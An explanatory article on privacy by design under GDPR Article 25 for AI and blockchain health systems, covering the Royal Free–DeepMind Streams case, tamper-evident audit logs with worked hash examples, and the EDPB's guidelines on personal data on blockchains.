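# Privacy by design for AI and blockchain health systems: what the principle requires in practice and how it is tested

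## What privacy by design asks of a health system

Privacy by design is the principle that the people who build a system should protect personal data through how they build it, from the first design decision until they switch the system off. It is a reaction against the habit of building first and adding a privacy notice or an access restriction afterwards. In a hospital, it affects ordinary decisions, such as whether a pharmacist can open a psychiatric file or what happens to the backups after the hospital deletes a record.

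European law has required privacy by design since May 2018. Blockchains (shared databases that make any change detectable) and AI models trained on patient records make this requirement harder to meet, because both can retain traces of patient data long after the hospital has any reason to keep the data.

### Origins

The idea goes back to *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), a joint report by the Dutch data protection authority, then called the Registratiekamer, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. It proposed a component called the identity protector, which replaces a person's real identity with a pseudonym so that most of an information system uses only the pseudonym. For instance, a hospital laboratory can analyse a blood sample using a sample number and a few clinical details, without receiving the patient's name from the ward.

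Ann Cavoukian, one of the report's authors, later became Ontario's privacy commissioner and turned the approach into a general doctrine. Cavoukian (2009) set out seven "foundational principles":

1. Act before privacy failures happen instead of repairing them.
2. Make privacy the default setting.
3. Embed privacy in the design.
4. Keep full functionality ("positive-sum, not zero-sum").
5. Protect data through their whole life.
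6. Keep the workings visible and open to checking.
7. Respect the user.

Cavoukian used "positive-sum" to mean that a system can have both privacy and its other functions. Writing for Standards University, she called the view that a system must give up one to have the other "both false and misleading".

Nobody could be fined for ignoring these principles until the European Union introduced the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), in particular its Article 25.

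### Whose data, and which data

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. For treatment records, the controller is normally the hospital, even when a software company runs the servers.

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymised data have no direct identifiers, but someone can still tie them to a person with additional information, such as a separate list that matches codes to names. The GDPR applies in full to pseudonymised data, which remain personal data, but not to anonymous data. Deciding whether data are anonymous requires considering all the means that the controller or anybody else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and available technology. Removing the names from a hospital dataset does not by itself make it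 anonymous, because a rare diagnosis, a birth year and a postcode may be enough to identify one patient. Data that are anonymous now can also become identifiable as technology changes. Regulators do test companies' claims that their health data are anonymous.

Lawmakers are arguing over this boundary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under one amendment, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily count as personal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, jointly objected that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance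 on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing definition stands for now.

### What Article 25 requires

Article 25(1) obliges the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the data protection principles into effect. The duty applies at two times: when the controller decides how the processing will work, and for as long as the processing runs. In choosing the measures, the controller must take into account:

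- the state of the art;
- the cost of implementation;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing;
- how likely and how severe the risks to people's rights and freedoms are.

Article 25(2) requires that, by default, the system process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it stores them and who can access them. The default settings must also prevent personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention.

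The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) leave little room to use the factors in Article 25(1) as excuses. On the state of the art, the EDPB expects controllers to keep up with what is available on the market, since a measure that was adequate at launch may stop being adequate. Neither techniques that exist only in research papers nor the sector's habits set the standard. A hospital may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but it may not choose an ineffective one because the effective one is expensive. Risk means risk to patients, and the hospital has to assess it case by case, even when it works from an established checklist.

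The guidelines centre on effectiveness. Because Article 25 prescribes no particular technology, the EDPB concludes that the measures must suit the particular processing and that the controller must be able to demonstrate that they work. It suggests performance indicators, such as the rate of false positives, the time the organisation takes to answer people who exercise their rights, or an expert's assessment. A controller may instead explain why it judges the measures to be effective. This option is a weakness because a hospital that has measured nothing can still offer a well-written argument, and a regulator then has to decide how far to believe it.

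Under the guidelines, privacy-enhancing technologies do not by themselves satisfy Article 25, so a hospital cannot show compliance merely by buying one. It must also switch off any function in purchased software that has no legal basis. The same duty applies to old systems, and if an old system cannot be made compliant, the controller may not use it for personal data. Fines for breaching Article 25 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though each member state decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies, which include many hospitals.

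### From principles to requirements

The measures have to implement the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. These principles are general, but each has a fairly concrete meaning in a hospital and can be tested in some way.

| Principle (Article 5) | Requirement for a hospital system | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Every use of a record has a documented legal ground, and patients can find out about it in plain language | Pick one data flow and trace it to its legal ground and to the notice patients received |
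| Purpose limitation | A technical barrier separates treatment records from research and commercial uses | Try to run a research query from a clinician's account |
| Data minimisation | Staff see only the patients they treat, and exports omit fields the task does not need | Compare the fields in an export with those the analysis uses |
| Accuracy | Each patient has one unique identifier, and a correction reaches every connected system | Correct a test record and search for the old value |
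| Storage limitation | A deletion routine reaches every copy, including backups, logs and research extracts | Delete a test patient, then try to recover the record |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Encryption, separate access rights and an access log that staff cannot edit | Attempt an unauthorised access and see whether an alert follows |
| Accountability | The hospital keeps the reasons for its design choices and the results of its tests | Ask for the evidence behind any other row |

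The EDPB illustrates data minimisation with a hospital example. By default, only the medical staff assigned to a patient's treatment can open the patient's file. If another department joins the treatment, its staff gain access too. After discharge and billing, access narrows to a small group in each department who answer requests for medical information. An engineer could specify these access rules almost as they stand.

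The right to erasure in Article 17 is the patient's counterpart to storage limitation. Patients can require the controller to delete their data in certain circumstances, such as when the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, or when the patient withdraws the consent on which the processing depended and no other legal ground exists. The controller must report what it has done within one month, which can be extended by two more. It must also tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

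The right to erasure has large exceptions, several of which matter in medicine. It does not apply where the law requires the hospital to keep the record, where the processing is needed for public health, or where erasure would make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it. A patient therefore usually cannot have the record of last year's operation removed from the hospital file. The right matters more for copies that leave the file, such as an extract for a software supplier, an entry in a shared ledger, or a training set.

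Most well-documented cases are European because European law requires privacy by design and grants a right to erasure, and regulators there publish guidance and decisions on both. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, has no general equivalent of either rule and binds only care providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors. It also lets a holder treat records as de-identified after removing 18 listed types of identifier or obtaining an expert's finding that the risk of re-identification is very small.

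Another of the guidelines' examples bears directly on blockchains. A health institution protects the accuracy of treatment journals by creating "immutable cryptographic time stamps" for the entries, so that it can recognise and trace any change. This design is sound for accuracy, but immutability is awkward in a system that must also be able to delete data.

### How a blockchain works

A blockchain is a database that several computers, called nodes, each keep in full. It stores entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a small change in the data gives a different one.

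In a simplified example, three hospitals share a log of which patient files their staff open, with one file number per block. Each block's fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous block's fingerprint by 31, adding the file number and dividing by 97. The first block has no predecessor, so its calculation uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Block | File number | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
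|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 530 | 24 | 13 |
| 3 | 618 | 13 | 51 |

Now an employee at one hospital wants to hide that somebody opened file 412, and changes the entry to 413. Block 1's fingerprint becomes 25, but block 2 still contains 24, so anyone who repeats the calculation sees the mismatch. The employee can write 25 into block 2, but that changes block 2's own fingerprint from 13 to 44, which no longer matches block 3. Writing 44 into block 3 makes the chain on this computer consistent again. However, the chain now ends in 42, while the copies at the other two hospitals end in 51, so comparing that one number exposes the change.

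The toy formula is far too weak for real use. File number 509 also gives the fingerprint 24, so a forger could substitute it for 412 without changing the fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs and makes it infeasible to find another file with the same fingerprint.

Hashing an eight-digit patient number does not on its own make the patient anonymous, because anyone who holds the hash can find the number by guessing. It is infeasible to calculate the input from a SHA-256 hash, but an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and a laptop that computes a few million hashes a second can try them all in about a minute. Adding a long, secret random value to the input before hashing prevents this guessing for as long as the value stays secret.

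The nodes also need a rule for agreeing on the next block, called a consensus mechanism. On a permissioned blockchain, where an authority decides who may take part, the members might take turns proposing a block and accept it once a set majority has confirmed it. Public blockchains admit anyone and need a rule that takes more resources. Bitcoin's nodes compete to solve a computational puzzle, while Ethereum's put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. On both permissioned and public blockchains, anyone who wants to change earlier blocks has to get enough of the other participants to agree, or overpower them.

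Suppose the patient with file 412 makes a valid erasure request. If the hospital removes the entry from block 1, the fingerprints stop matching, just as they did for the forger, so the check cannot distinguish a lawful deletion from tampering. The other nodes also still have their copies. Three hospitals on a permissioned chain could agree to rebuild it, but on a public chain thousands of strangers hold the copies. Many designers therefore keep the records off-chain, in an ordinary database where they can be deleted, and put only a hash or another reference on-chain. European regulators have written separate rules on what may go on a chain.

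### How a model is trained, and what stays in it

A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit known examples.

A simple model might predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital by multiplying a severity score by a single weight, *w*. If *w* starts at 0.5, the model predicts 1 day for a first patient with a severity of 2, who actually stayed 3 days. The training program squares the difference to get the error, then calculates how the error changes with *w*. This slope, the gradient, is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. The program then moves *w* a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.4 to 0.9, and the prediction improves to 1.8 days. A second patient, with a severity of 1 and a stay of 2 days, raises *w* by another 0.11,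 to 1.01.

Subtracting the first patient's correction of 0.4 does not fully remove that patient's influence. It leaves 0.61, but if the program had never seen the first patient, it would have started the second from 0.5, made a larger correction of 0.15 and arrived at 0.65. The results differ because the first patient also changed the size of the second patient's correction. In a real model with billions of weights and millions of such steps, each record influences every later correction, so simple subtraction cannot remove its effect.

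A single record usually has little influence on a model, which mostly learns patterns that many patients share. But a large model has enough weights to store some examples more or less whole, and training favours this because a memorised example produces almost no error. The risk is highest for unusual records, which no general pattern covers, and for records that appear several times. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They generated large amounts of text, sifted it, and recovered hundreds of passages word for word from the training data, including some people's names and phone numbers. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out only whether a given person's data were in the training set, but if the set came from an HIV clinic, confirming that they were can reveal the person's diagnosis.

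The reliable way to remove a patient's data from a trained model is to retrain the model from the beginning without that patient's record. This can be very expensive, and the developer must have kept the rest of the training data. Researchers are working on cheaper approximations, called machine unlearning, but someone must then show that the approximation has removed what it should.

Blockchains and trained models can thus both hold personal data that their operators cannot easily remove. A hospital can find the exact block that holds a patient's data, but removing the entry breaks the chain, and other people hold copies. With a model, the hospital may have the only copy and still be unable to identify the weights that encode the patient's data. If Article 25 means that a system that cannot be made compliant may not process personal data, the decisive choices come before the first block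 is written or the first training run begins, when leaving patient data out is easy.

### Is the principle too vague to build from?

Engineers have criticised privacy by design for nearly as long as regulators have promoted it. In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), the computer scientists Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued that Cavoukian's principles do not tell engineers what to do, and that an organisation could collect whatever data it liked and still claim to follow them. They wanted engineers to start with data minimisation, and illustrated this with systems for electronic petitions and road tolls. In a simple toll system, cars report their positions to a central server, which calculates the bill. In the alternative, a device in the car calculates the fee and sends only the total, with cryptographic evidence that the calculation was done correctly. Alshammari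 and Simpson, in *Towards a Principled Approach for Engineering Privacy by Design* (2016), also found a lack of systematic methods for putting the principles into engineering practice.

Critics were still dissatisfied after the principle became law. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has argued that Article 25 is too vaguely worded to tell companies what design it requires. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, found that the article is unclear about its methods, communicates poorly with the engineers who would have to carry it out, and gives them too little incentive to do so.

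*The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it* attributes part of the trouble to the GDPR itself. Some of the GDPR's principles call for "soft" privacy measures, where the controller holds the data and people have rights against the controller. Data minimisation calls for "hard" measures, which reduce or eliminate data sharing. In a hospital, a portal where patients see who has opened their file is a soft measure, while a system in which the records never leave the hospital is a hard one. Article 25 does not specify which the hospital must build, and the only technique it names is pseudonymisation.

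Regulators reply that a short legal article was never meant to contain the detail, and that it now exists elsewhere. The EDPB's guidelines list design elements for every principle. The *Guide to Privacy by Design* from the AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, starts with Cavoukian's principles and then covers privacy requirements and privacy engineering. *Data Protection Engineering* (2022), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, acknowledges that with new technologies the principles cannot be implemented in the traditional, "intuitive" way, and that designers must sometimes radically rethink the processing. Universities have also contributed methods. A team using LINDDUN, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, draws every data flow in a system and checks each one against a catalogue of privacy threats, such as an outsider linking two records to the same patient.

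This answers much of the complaint, at least for conventional hospital software, because a team deciding on access rights, retention periods or logging can find specific, usable advice. It is less convincing for trained models. The 2020 guidelines advise on accurate and unbiased training data, and on pseudonymising it, but they set no limit on how much a finished model may reveal about the people in its training set. The EDPB also describes its design elements and examples as "neither exhaustive nor binding". A hospital therefore has to choose its own measures and tests, and for high-risk processing it must set out the risks and safeguards in an impact assessment before the processing starts. Flaws in those choices may become clear only when a regulator or an attacker runs a harder test.

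## The Royal Free and DeepMind: patient records shared before privacy was assessed

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals in north London, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients before assessing the privacy risks. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, was building Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury. This is a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. The GDPR did not yet apply, so the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), judged the project under the Data Protection Act 1998. But Article 25 of the GDPR now requires the design steps that the ICO found missing.

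### The agreement and the app

The trust signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK on 29 September 2015. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in a later lawsuit over the transfer, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the data covered people who had attended the trust's hospitals, or whose blood tests its laboratories had processed, in the previous five years. The trust copied these records to DeepMind in October 2015 and then kept a live feed running until September 2017. The trust's computers generated a message whenever a patient was admitted or discharged, or when staff ordered a test or received a result. Every message identified the patient, and some included free-text notes by clinicians.

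The agreement also allowed Google and DeepMind to use the data for more than direct patient care. In October 2015 the companies applied for ethics approval for a separate project to predict kidney injury and general deterioration using machine learning. They obtained approval in November but, according to their evidence in the lawsuit, did not pursue the project.

Streams contained no learned model. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), outside reviewers whom DeepMind appointed and funded, described it as displaying alerts from a standard NHS England algorithm on handheld devices. The algorithm compares a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, with a baseline from the patient's earlier results. A rise to 1.5 times the baseline triggers a stage 1 alert, twice the baseline triggers stage 2, and three times triggers stage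 3. For example, a patient with a baseline of 80 micromoles per litre and a new result of 168 has a ratio of 2.1, which triggers a stage 2 alert.

The privacy problem at the Royal Free was how many records the trust copied to another company, and for what purpose, because running this rule on a patient's results stores none of their data in a model's weights. The algorithm needs earlier creatinine results to establish a baseline, which is a good reason to hold some history but a weaker reason to hold five years of messages about every patient.

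### What the Information Commissioner found

The journalist Hal Hodson revealed the agreement in *New Scientist* in April 2016. The ICO investigated for about a year and ruled against the trust on 3 July 2017.

In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote that the trust assessed the project's effect on privacy only after DeepMind had the records. By then, the trust had signed the contract and settled how much data to send, so the assessment could no longer shape either decision.

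The ICO was also not persuaded that it was necessary and proportionate to disclose 1.6 million records to test the app. The trust had skipped data minimisation, which would have meant working out what the test had to show and then how many records that would take. The number of records DeepMind used in testing is still disputed. Google's witness put it at 200 to 300 patients, while the claimant in the lawsuit read an ICO letter as meaning all 1.6 million. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide between them. If Google's figure is right, the tests used fewer than one in 5,000 of the records.

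DeepMind had alternatives to real records for at least part of the work. It had used made-up data while designing the app, and by 2017 it had built large-scale simulated hospital data for demonstrations and testing, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. The trust defended using real records on grounds of patient safety. Royal Free London quoted a patient governor, a long-term kidney patient, who said he would expect any new service to have been "thoroughly tested before use". That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many patients' records a thorough test needs.

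The ICO's press release on the ruling, *Royal Free* (2017), reported that the trust had not adequately informed patients and that they would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The trust needed to give patients a clear notice and a practical way to object before it switched on the feed.

These failures stemmed from an unclear purpose. The trust had relied on implied consent, the assumption that patients accept the sharing of their information among those who treat them, as when a doctor sends a sample to the laboratory. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, told the trust in February 2017 that implied consent did not cover the transfer to DeepMind. According to ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*, she concluded that the purpose of the transfer was to test Streams, not to provide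 direct care. The ICO also found no satisfactory legal basis for the testing. If the trust had treated testing and clinical use as separate purposes from the beginning, it would have had to find a legal ground for each. English law allows confidential patient information to be shared without consent in specific circumstances, under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, but the trust did not use this procedure.

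### Was DeepMind an ordinary supplier?

Hodson and the legal scholar Julia Powles had already criticised the project in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). They argued that DeepMind had no care relationship with most of the people whose records it held, since most would never be treated for kidney injury. They also objected that the trust and the company had made the deal without telling the public, and that outsiders could do little to check what DeepMind did with the data.

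DeepMind and the trust replied jointly that the paper misrepresented how the NHS works. They said every trust uses IT systems to show clinicians current and past patient information, under the same rules. DeepMind (2017) later pointed out that the ICO, too, had recognised it as a data processor, a company that handles data on the controller's instructions. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) called DeepMind's involvement a "red herring", because most of the criticisms would also have applied if the trust had built the app itself.

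The ruling confirmed much of what Powles and Hodson had said about patients, and DeepMind publicly admitted that it had made mistakes. The ICO agreed with DeepMind about the company's legal role, so it addressed its demands to the trust. However, the comparison with an ordinary IT supplier fits the original agreement poorly, because the agreement allowed uses beyond patient care. The review panel also criticised the lack of clarity in this agreement, which the parties replaced in November 2016.

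### Undertakings, an audit and a lawsuit

The ICO did not fine the trust, although it could have imposed up to £500,000 for a sufficiently serious breach. It asked the trust to sign an undertaking to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps on transparency;
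- commission an outside audit and share the results with the ICO.

The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit, which the trust published in June 2018. Royal Free London said the audit found that its use of Streams was lawful and complied with data protection law, with some room for improvement. King (2018) reported in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* that the auditors were to examine the trust's current arrangements with DeepMind, which differed from those of 2015. The campaign group medConfidential complained that the audit did not explain why the trust had collected 1.6 million records.

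Linklaters did address confidentiality during testing, arguing that a disclosure breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional, and that testing was an aspect of direct care. The National Data Guardian (2018) rejected both arguments in a letter to the ICO. Caldicott held that the test should be what patients reasonably expect, and noted that the audit relied heavily on a pre-Human Rights Act court case about anonymised data. She added that an app still being tested could not be relied on for treatment, so any contribution it made to care was secondary.

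The ICO closed the case in its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019). It agreed with Caldicott about confidentiality, but it now accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. Two years earlier, it had found the trust's justification unpersuasive. The statement gives no figures and does not explain why the ICO changed its mind, so readers cannot tell how far the new justification rested on evidence from the tests.

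Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sought compensation for everyone affected. He first sued Google and DeepMind under data protection law but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court blocked a similar mass action in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). He then sued for misuse of private information. Under English procedure, one person may represent a whole class only if all its members have the same interest. Both sides took this to mean that each of the 1.6 million people in the class needed a realistic chance of winning. The High Court therefore considered the weakest possible claimant, someone who had visited once, for nothing sensitive, and had already posted about the visit on social media. It found that this person would lose and dismissed the whole action in May 2023.

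The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. That is the last judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, the case history published by the law reporters ICLR. The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether any patient had a valid claim. Both sides accepted that individual patients who were not out of time might still sue and win. No court has therefore ruled on whether the 2015 transfer was lawful.

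### Verifiable Data Audit

In March 2017, while the ICO was still investigating, DeepMind proposed a technical way for a hospital to know what a supplier does with its data. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) described a planned log that would gain an entry every time DeepMind's systems touched patient data. Each entry would record which data the system had used and why, for instance to check a blood test against the NHS algorithm. The log would be append-only, meaning that nobody could remove or change an entry without being noticed. Hospital staff would search it in real time and set alarms for unusual activity.

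The proposal used the linked fingerprints of a blockchain but not its network of equal participants. Suleyman and Laurie saw no need for a resource-intensive consensus mechanism, because hospitals or national bodies could be trusted to check the log. They also replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, represents the whole log. Laurie and other Google engineers had already used Merkle trees in Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites.

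The toy formula from the blockchain example also works for a small tree. Suppose staff open files 412, 530, 618 and 745. Each entry's fingerprint is the remainder after dividing the file number by 97. To combine two fingerprints, the log multiplies the left one by 31, adds the right one, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Part of the log | Calculation before taking the remainder | Fingerprint |
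|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 412 | 24 |
| Entry 2 | 530 | 45 |
| Entry 3 | 618 | 36 |
| Entry 4 | 745 | 66 |
| Entries 1 and 2 | 31 × 24 + 45 = 789 | 13 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 31 × 36 + 66 = 1,182 | 18 |
| Root | 31 × 13 + 18 = 421 | 33 |

The hospital's auditor writes down the root, 33, and the number of entries. That night somebody at the supplier deletes entry 2 to hide that file 530 was opened. Files 412 and 618 now form the first pair, with the fingerprint 4, and file 745 has no partner, so its 66 moves up unchanged. The new root is the remainder when 31 × 4 + 66 is divided by 97, which is 93, and the auditor sees that it doesn't match the recorded 33. Adding a harmless entry for file 801 at the end restores the count to four, but the root becomes 61, which doesn't match either.

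If someone instead adds file 801 as a fifth entry, with the fingerprint 25, and deletes nothing, the new root is the remainder of 31 × 33 + 25, or 78. The auditor needs only the old root and the new fingerprint to confirm that the longer log still contains the first four entries unchanged.

Checking one entry is quick too. To confirm that file 618 is in the original log, the auditor needs its neighbour's fingerprint, 66, and the other pair's fingerprint, 13. The auditor can use these to recompute 33 without revealing the other entries, provided the log uses a secure hash and combines each entry with a secret random value before hashing it. In a log of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough.

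This depends on the auditor keeping the old root somewhere the supplier cannot reach. If the supplier holds the only copy, it can delete an entry, recalculate the tree and present the result as the original. Auditors must also compare their roots with each other, or the supplier could show each a different log.

### Why an access log protects patients

The European Court of Human Rights considered a hospital's lack of such a log in *I v. Finland* (2008). The applicant, a nurse with HIV, worked in the eye clinic of the public hospital that treated her for the infection. In 1992, when staff could freely open the hospital's patient register, she began to suspect that her colleagues knew her diagnosis. She later asked who had read her file, but the hospital could not tell her. Its system showed only the five most recent consultations, identified the department but not the person, and deleted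 this information once the file went back to the archive. The Finnish courts rejected her claim for compensation because she could not prove that anyone had looked at her file.

The Strasbourg court found that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The hospital's failure to secure the records was enough, so the court did not require proof that a colleague had read the file. She would have been in a better position before the Finnish courts if the hospital had restricted access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened the file. A reliable log is therefore itself a privacy safeguard, because it gives patients evidence they cannot collect themselves. It may also deter staff who know their names will be in it.

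But the court also wanted protection that keeps unauthorised people out. A log cannot do this, because the colleague has already read the diagnosis by the time an entry appears. Keeping people out takes access rules like those in the EDPB's hospital example. At the Royal Free, even a perfect log would have accurately recorded the October 2015 transfer as authorised for testing Streams, although the number of records was excessive. The review panel made a similar point when it praised the proposal but said it was no substitute for open discussion of how and why data are used.

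A log can also be incomplete even if no one has altered it. A program that reads the database without passing through the logging software leaves no entry, a problem Suleyman and Laurie called "blind spots". They expected that ruling this out would require mathematical proofs about the code, together with expert audits of the software and the data centre. An append-only log also holds personal data about patients and staff, so its designers must reconcile it with the right to erasure and its exceptions.

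### Was it ever deployed?

DeepMind appears never to have put Verifiable Data Audit into use. In July 2017 DeepMind Health (2017) promised to launch the "first steps" that year, including a log of every access by people and machines. The design studio Projects by IF researched and prototyped an audit log that patients could read (*DeepMind Health*). But in June 2018 the company's self-assessment for the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) still described the system as under development. Google took over the Streams team in 2019, and there is no public record of a hospital using the finished system. The Royal Free stopped using Streams for kidney injury in about November 2019 and had given up the app altogether by January 2023.

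The idea was technically feasible. In 2018 Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues presented VAMS, a research system that lets people check who has accessed their data and lets auditors look for policy breaches. They built one version on Trillian, the open-source software that DeepMind had planned to use, and another on a permissioned blockchain.

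## The European rules for personal data on a blockchain

Whether a hospital may put patient data on a blockchain depends largely on what it can do when a patient asks for the data to be erased. The most detailed regulatory answer is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB adopted a draft in April 2025, took comments until June and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. The guidelines are not law, but the national authorities that enforce the GDPR sit on the EDPB, so a hospital that ignores them should expect to have to explain why.

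The French data protection authority, the CNIL, issued earlier guidance in *Blockchain and the GDPR* (2018). It told developers to ask very early whether they needed a blockchain, and not to store personal data on one in clear text. It also named commitments, keyed hashes and encryption as ways to come closer to erasure, but did not promise that any of them would satisfy the law. The CNIL wanted a European response, which came almost eight years later.

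In an invented example, four hospitals, each a separate legal entity, form a group and plan a shared ledger of research consents. Each entry will record that a patient has joined or left a particular study. The hospitals want to prevent any member from quietly backdating a consent.

### Four questions before the first block

The EDPB expects a controller to answer four questions, and to document the answers, before it introduces a blockchain:

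1. Will the data on the blockchain include personal data?
2. If so, why is a blockchain necessary, and what are the alternatives?
3. What type of blockchain should the controller use?
4. Which technical and organisational measures will it take?

The timing matters because a blockchain has no standard procedure for deleting transactions, which makes it hard to abandon once it is running.

The consent ledger will contain personal data. The content of an entry, called the payload, links a patient to a study, and the study's name alone may reveal a diagnosis. Each transaction also carries metadata, including an identifier for the sender, usually a public key that others use to check the sender's digital signature. If patients sign their own consents, anyone who connects a key to a patient can follow that patient through every later study. The group can avoid this by having each hospital sign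 for its patients with a single institutional key.

Necessity is harder for the group to show. The EDPB wants the controller to explain why it could not reasonably achieve its aim in a less intrusive way. It cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment under which "necessary" means more than useful or desirable but less than indispensable. An ordinary database with an append-only log, like the one DeepMind planned, would also expose a backdated consent, as long as the hospitals and an auditor kept their own copies of the log's root. A blockchain adds something only if the hospitals cannot agree on anybody to run that database, which hospitals under common management will struggle to show.

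The case would be even weaker if the four hospitals were a single legal entity. Parts of the guidelines do not cover a chain that one entity generates and controls for itself, though the EDPB still expects an assessment of whether the chain is necessary. The CNIL regarded private chains under a single operator as "traditional" distributed databases.

If the group can justify a blockchain, the ledger should be private, because nobody outside the group needs to read research consents. Article 25(2) forbids making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people, so the EDPB allows a public chain only where at least one purpose of the processing requires public access. The ledger should also be permissioned. An organisation that wants a different arrangement needs documented reasons, and even then the EDPB tells it to reconsider whether blockchain is the right technology.

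A private chain does not comply automatically, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) pointed out in a briefing on the draft. In the simplest version of the consent ledger, staff at all four hospitals could read every entry, although one hospital has no reason to know that another's patient has joined an HIV study. The group could consider what the EDPB calls a "zero-knowledge" architecture, which uses cryptography to hide the parties to a transaction from most readers. The group also has to decide what each entry will contain.

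### Who answers for the data

The EDPB prefers permissioned chains mainly because an authority controls access to them, which makes it easier for patients and regulators to find out who is responsible. Where the law does not assign the roles, the EDPB wants an assessment of who actually determines the purposes and means of each processing activity.

Each hospital in the group decides to record its own patients' consents, which makes it a controller for those entries. The CNIL took the same view in 2018, finding that the participant who decides to register data is in many cases the controller. The four hospitals also jointly decide what an entry contains and how long it lasts, so they are probably joint controllers of the shared ledger. If so, the GDPR requires them to agree on who does what, including who answers patients' requests.

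Other organisations may run nodes. A cloud company that does so on the hospitals' instructions is a processor and needs a contract under Article 28. A university that used the ledger for its own research would be a controller. If a node is outside the European Economic Area, the hospitals must comply with the GDPR's rules on international transfers, for example by having the operator sign standard contractual clauses before it joins.

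Public chains are harder because nobody appoints the nodes. The EDPB says a node that only checks whether transactions meet technical criteria might not be a controller. Nodes may be controllers if they decisively influence the purposes and essential means of the processing, for instance by choosing which transactions enter the next block or by agreeing to change the protocol. In such cases, the EDPB "strongly encourages" the nodes to form a consortium or another legal entity, which would then be the controller.

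The controller is also responsible for decisions that software on the chain makes. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that acts automatically when certain conditions are met. The hospitals might use one to enrol or reject patients by comparing their details with a trial's criteria, with no human involved. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and rejection from a cancer trial could well be one. A smart contract that only stores a patient's consent makes no such decision. Where Article 22 applies, the EDPB requires that patients be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, even if the contract has already run. The hospitals would therefore need staff with the power to overrule the program, and would have to record the new outcome in a later transaction.

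### What may go on the chain, and for how long

EFDPO's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data through blockchains* reported in April 2025 that the general rule is to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. In the stricter detailed advice of the final guidelines, the EDPB considers on-chain storage of personal data generally inadvisable and tells controllers to keep such data out of the content of transactions. If a controller needs to represent personal data on-chain, it should use a proof of existence, such as a keyed hash or a commitment, and keep the data themselves elsewhere.

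A narrow exception covers information that must stay public for as long as the chain exists. The purpose must also justify keeping it public, and an impact assessment must show that the controller has dealt with the risks. Research consents would not qualify, since nobody needs to publish them.

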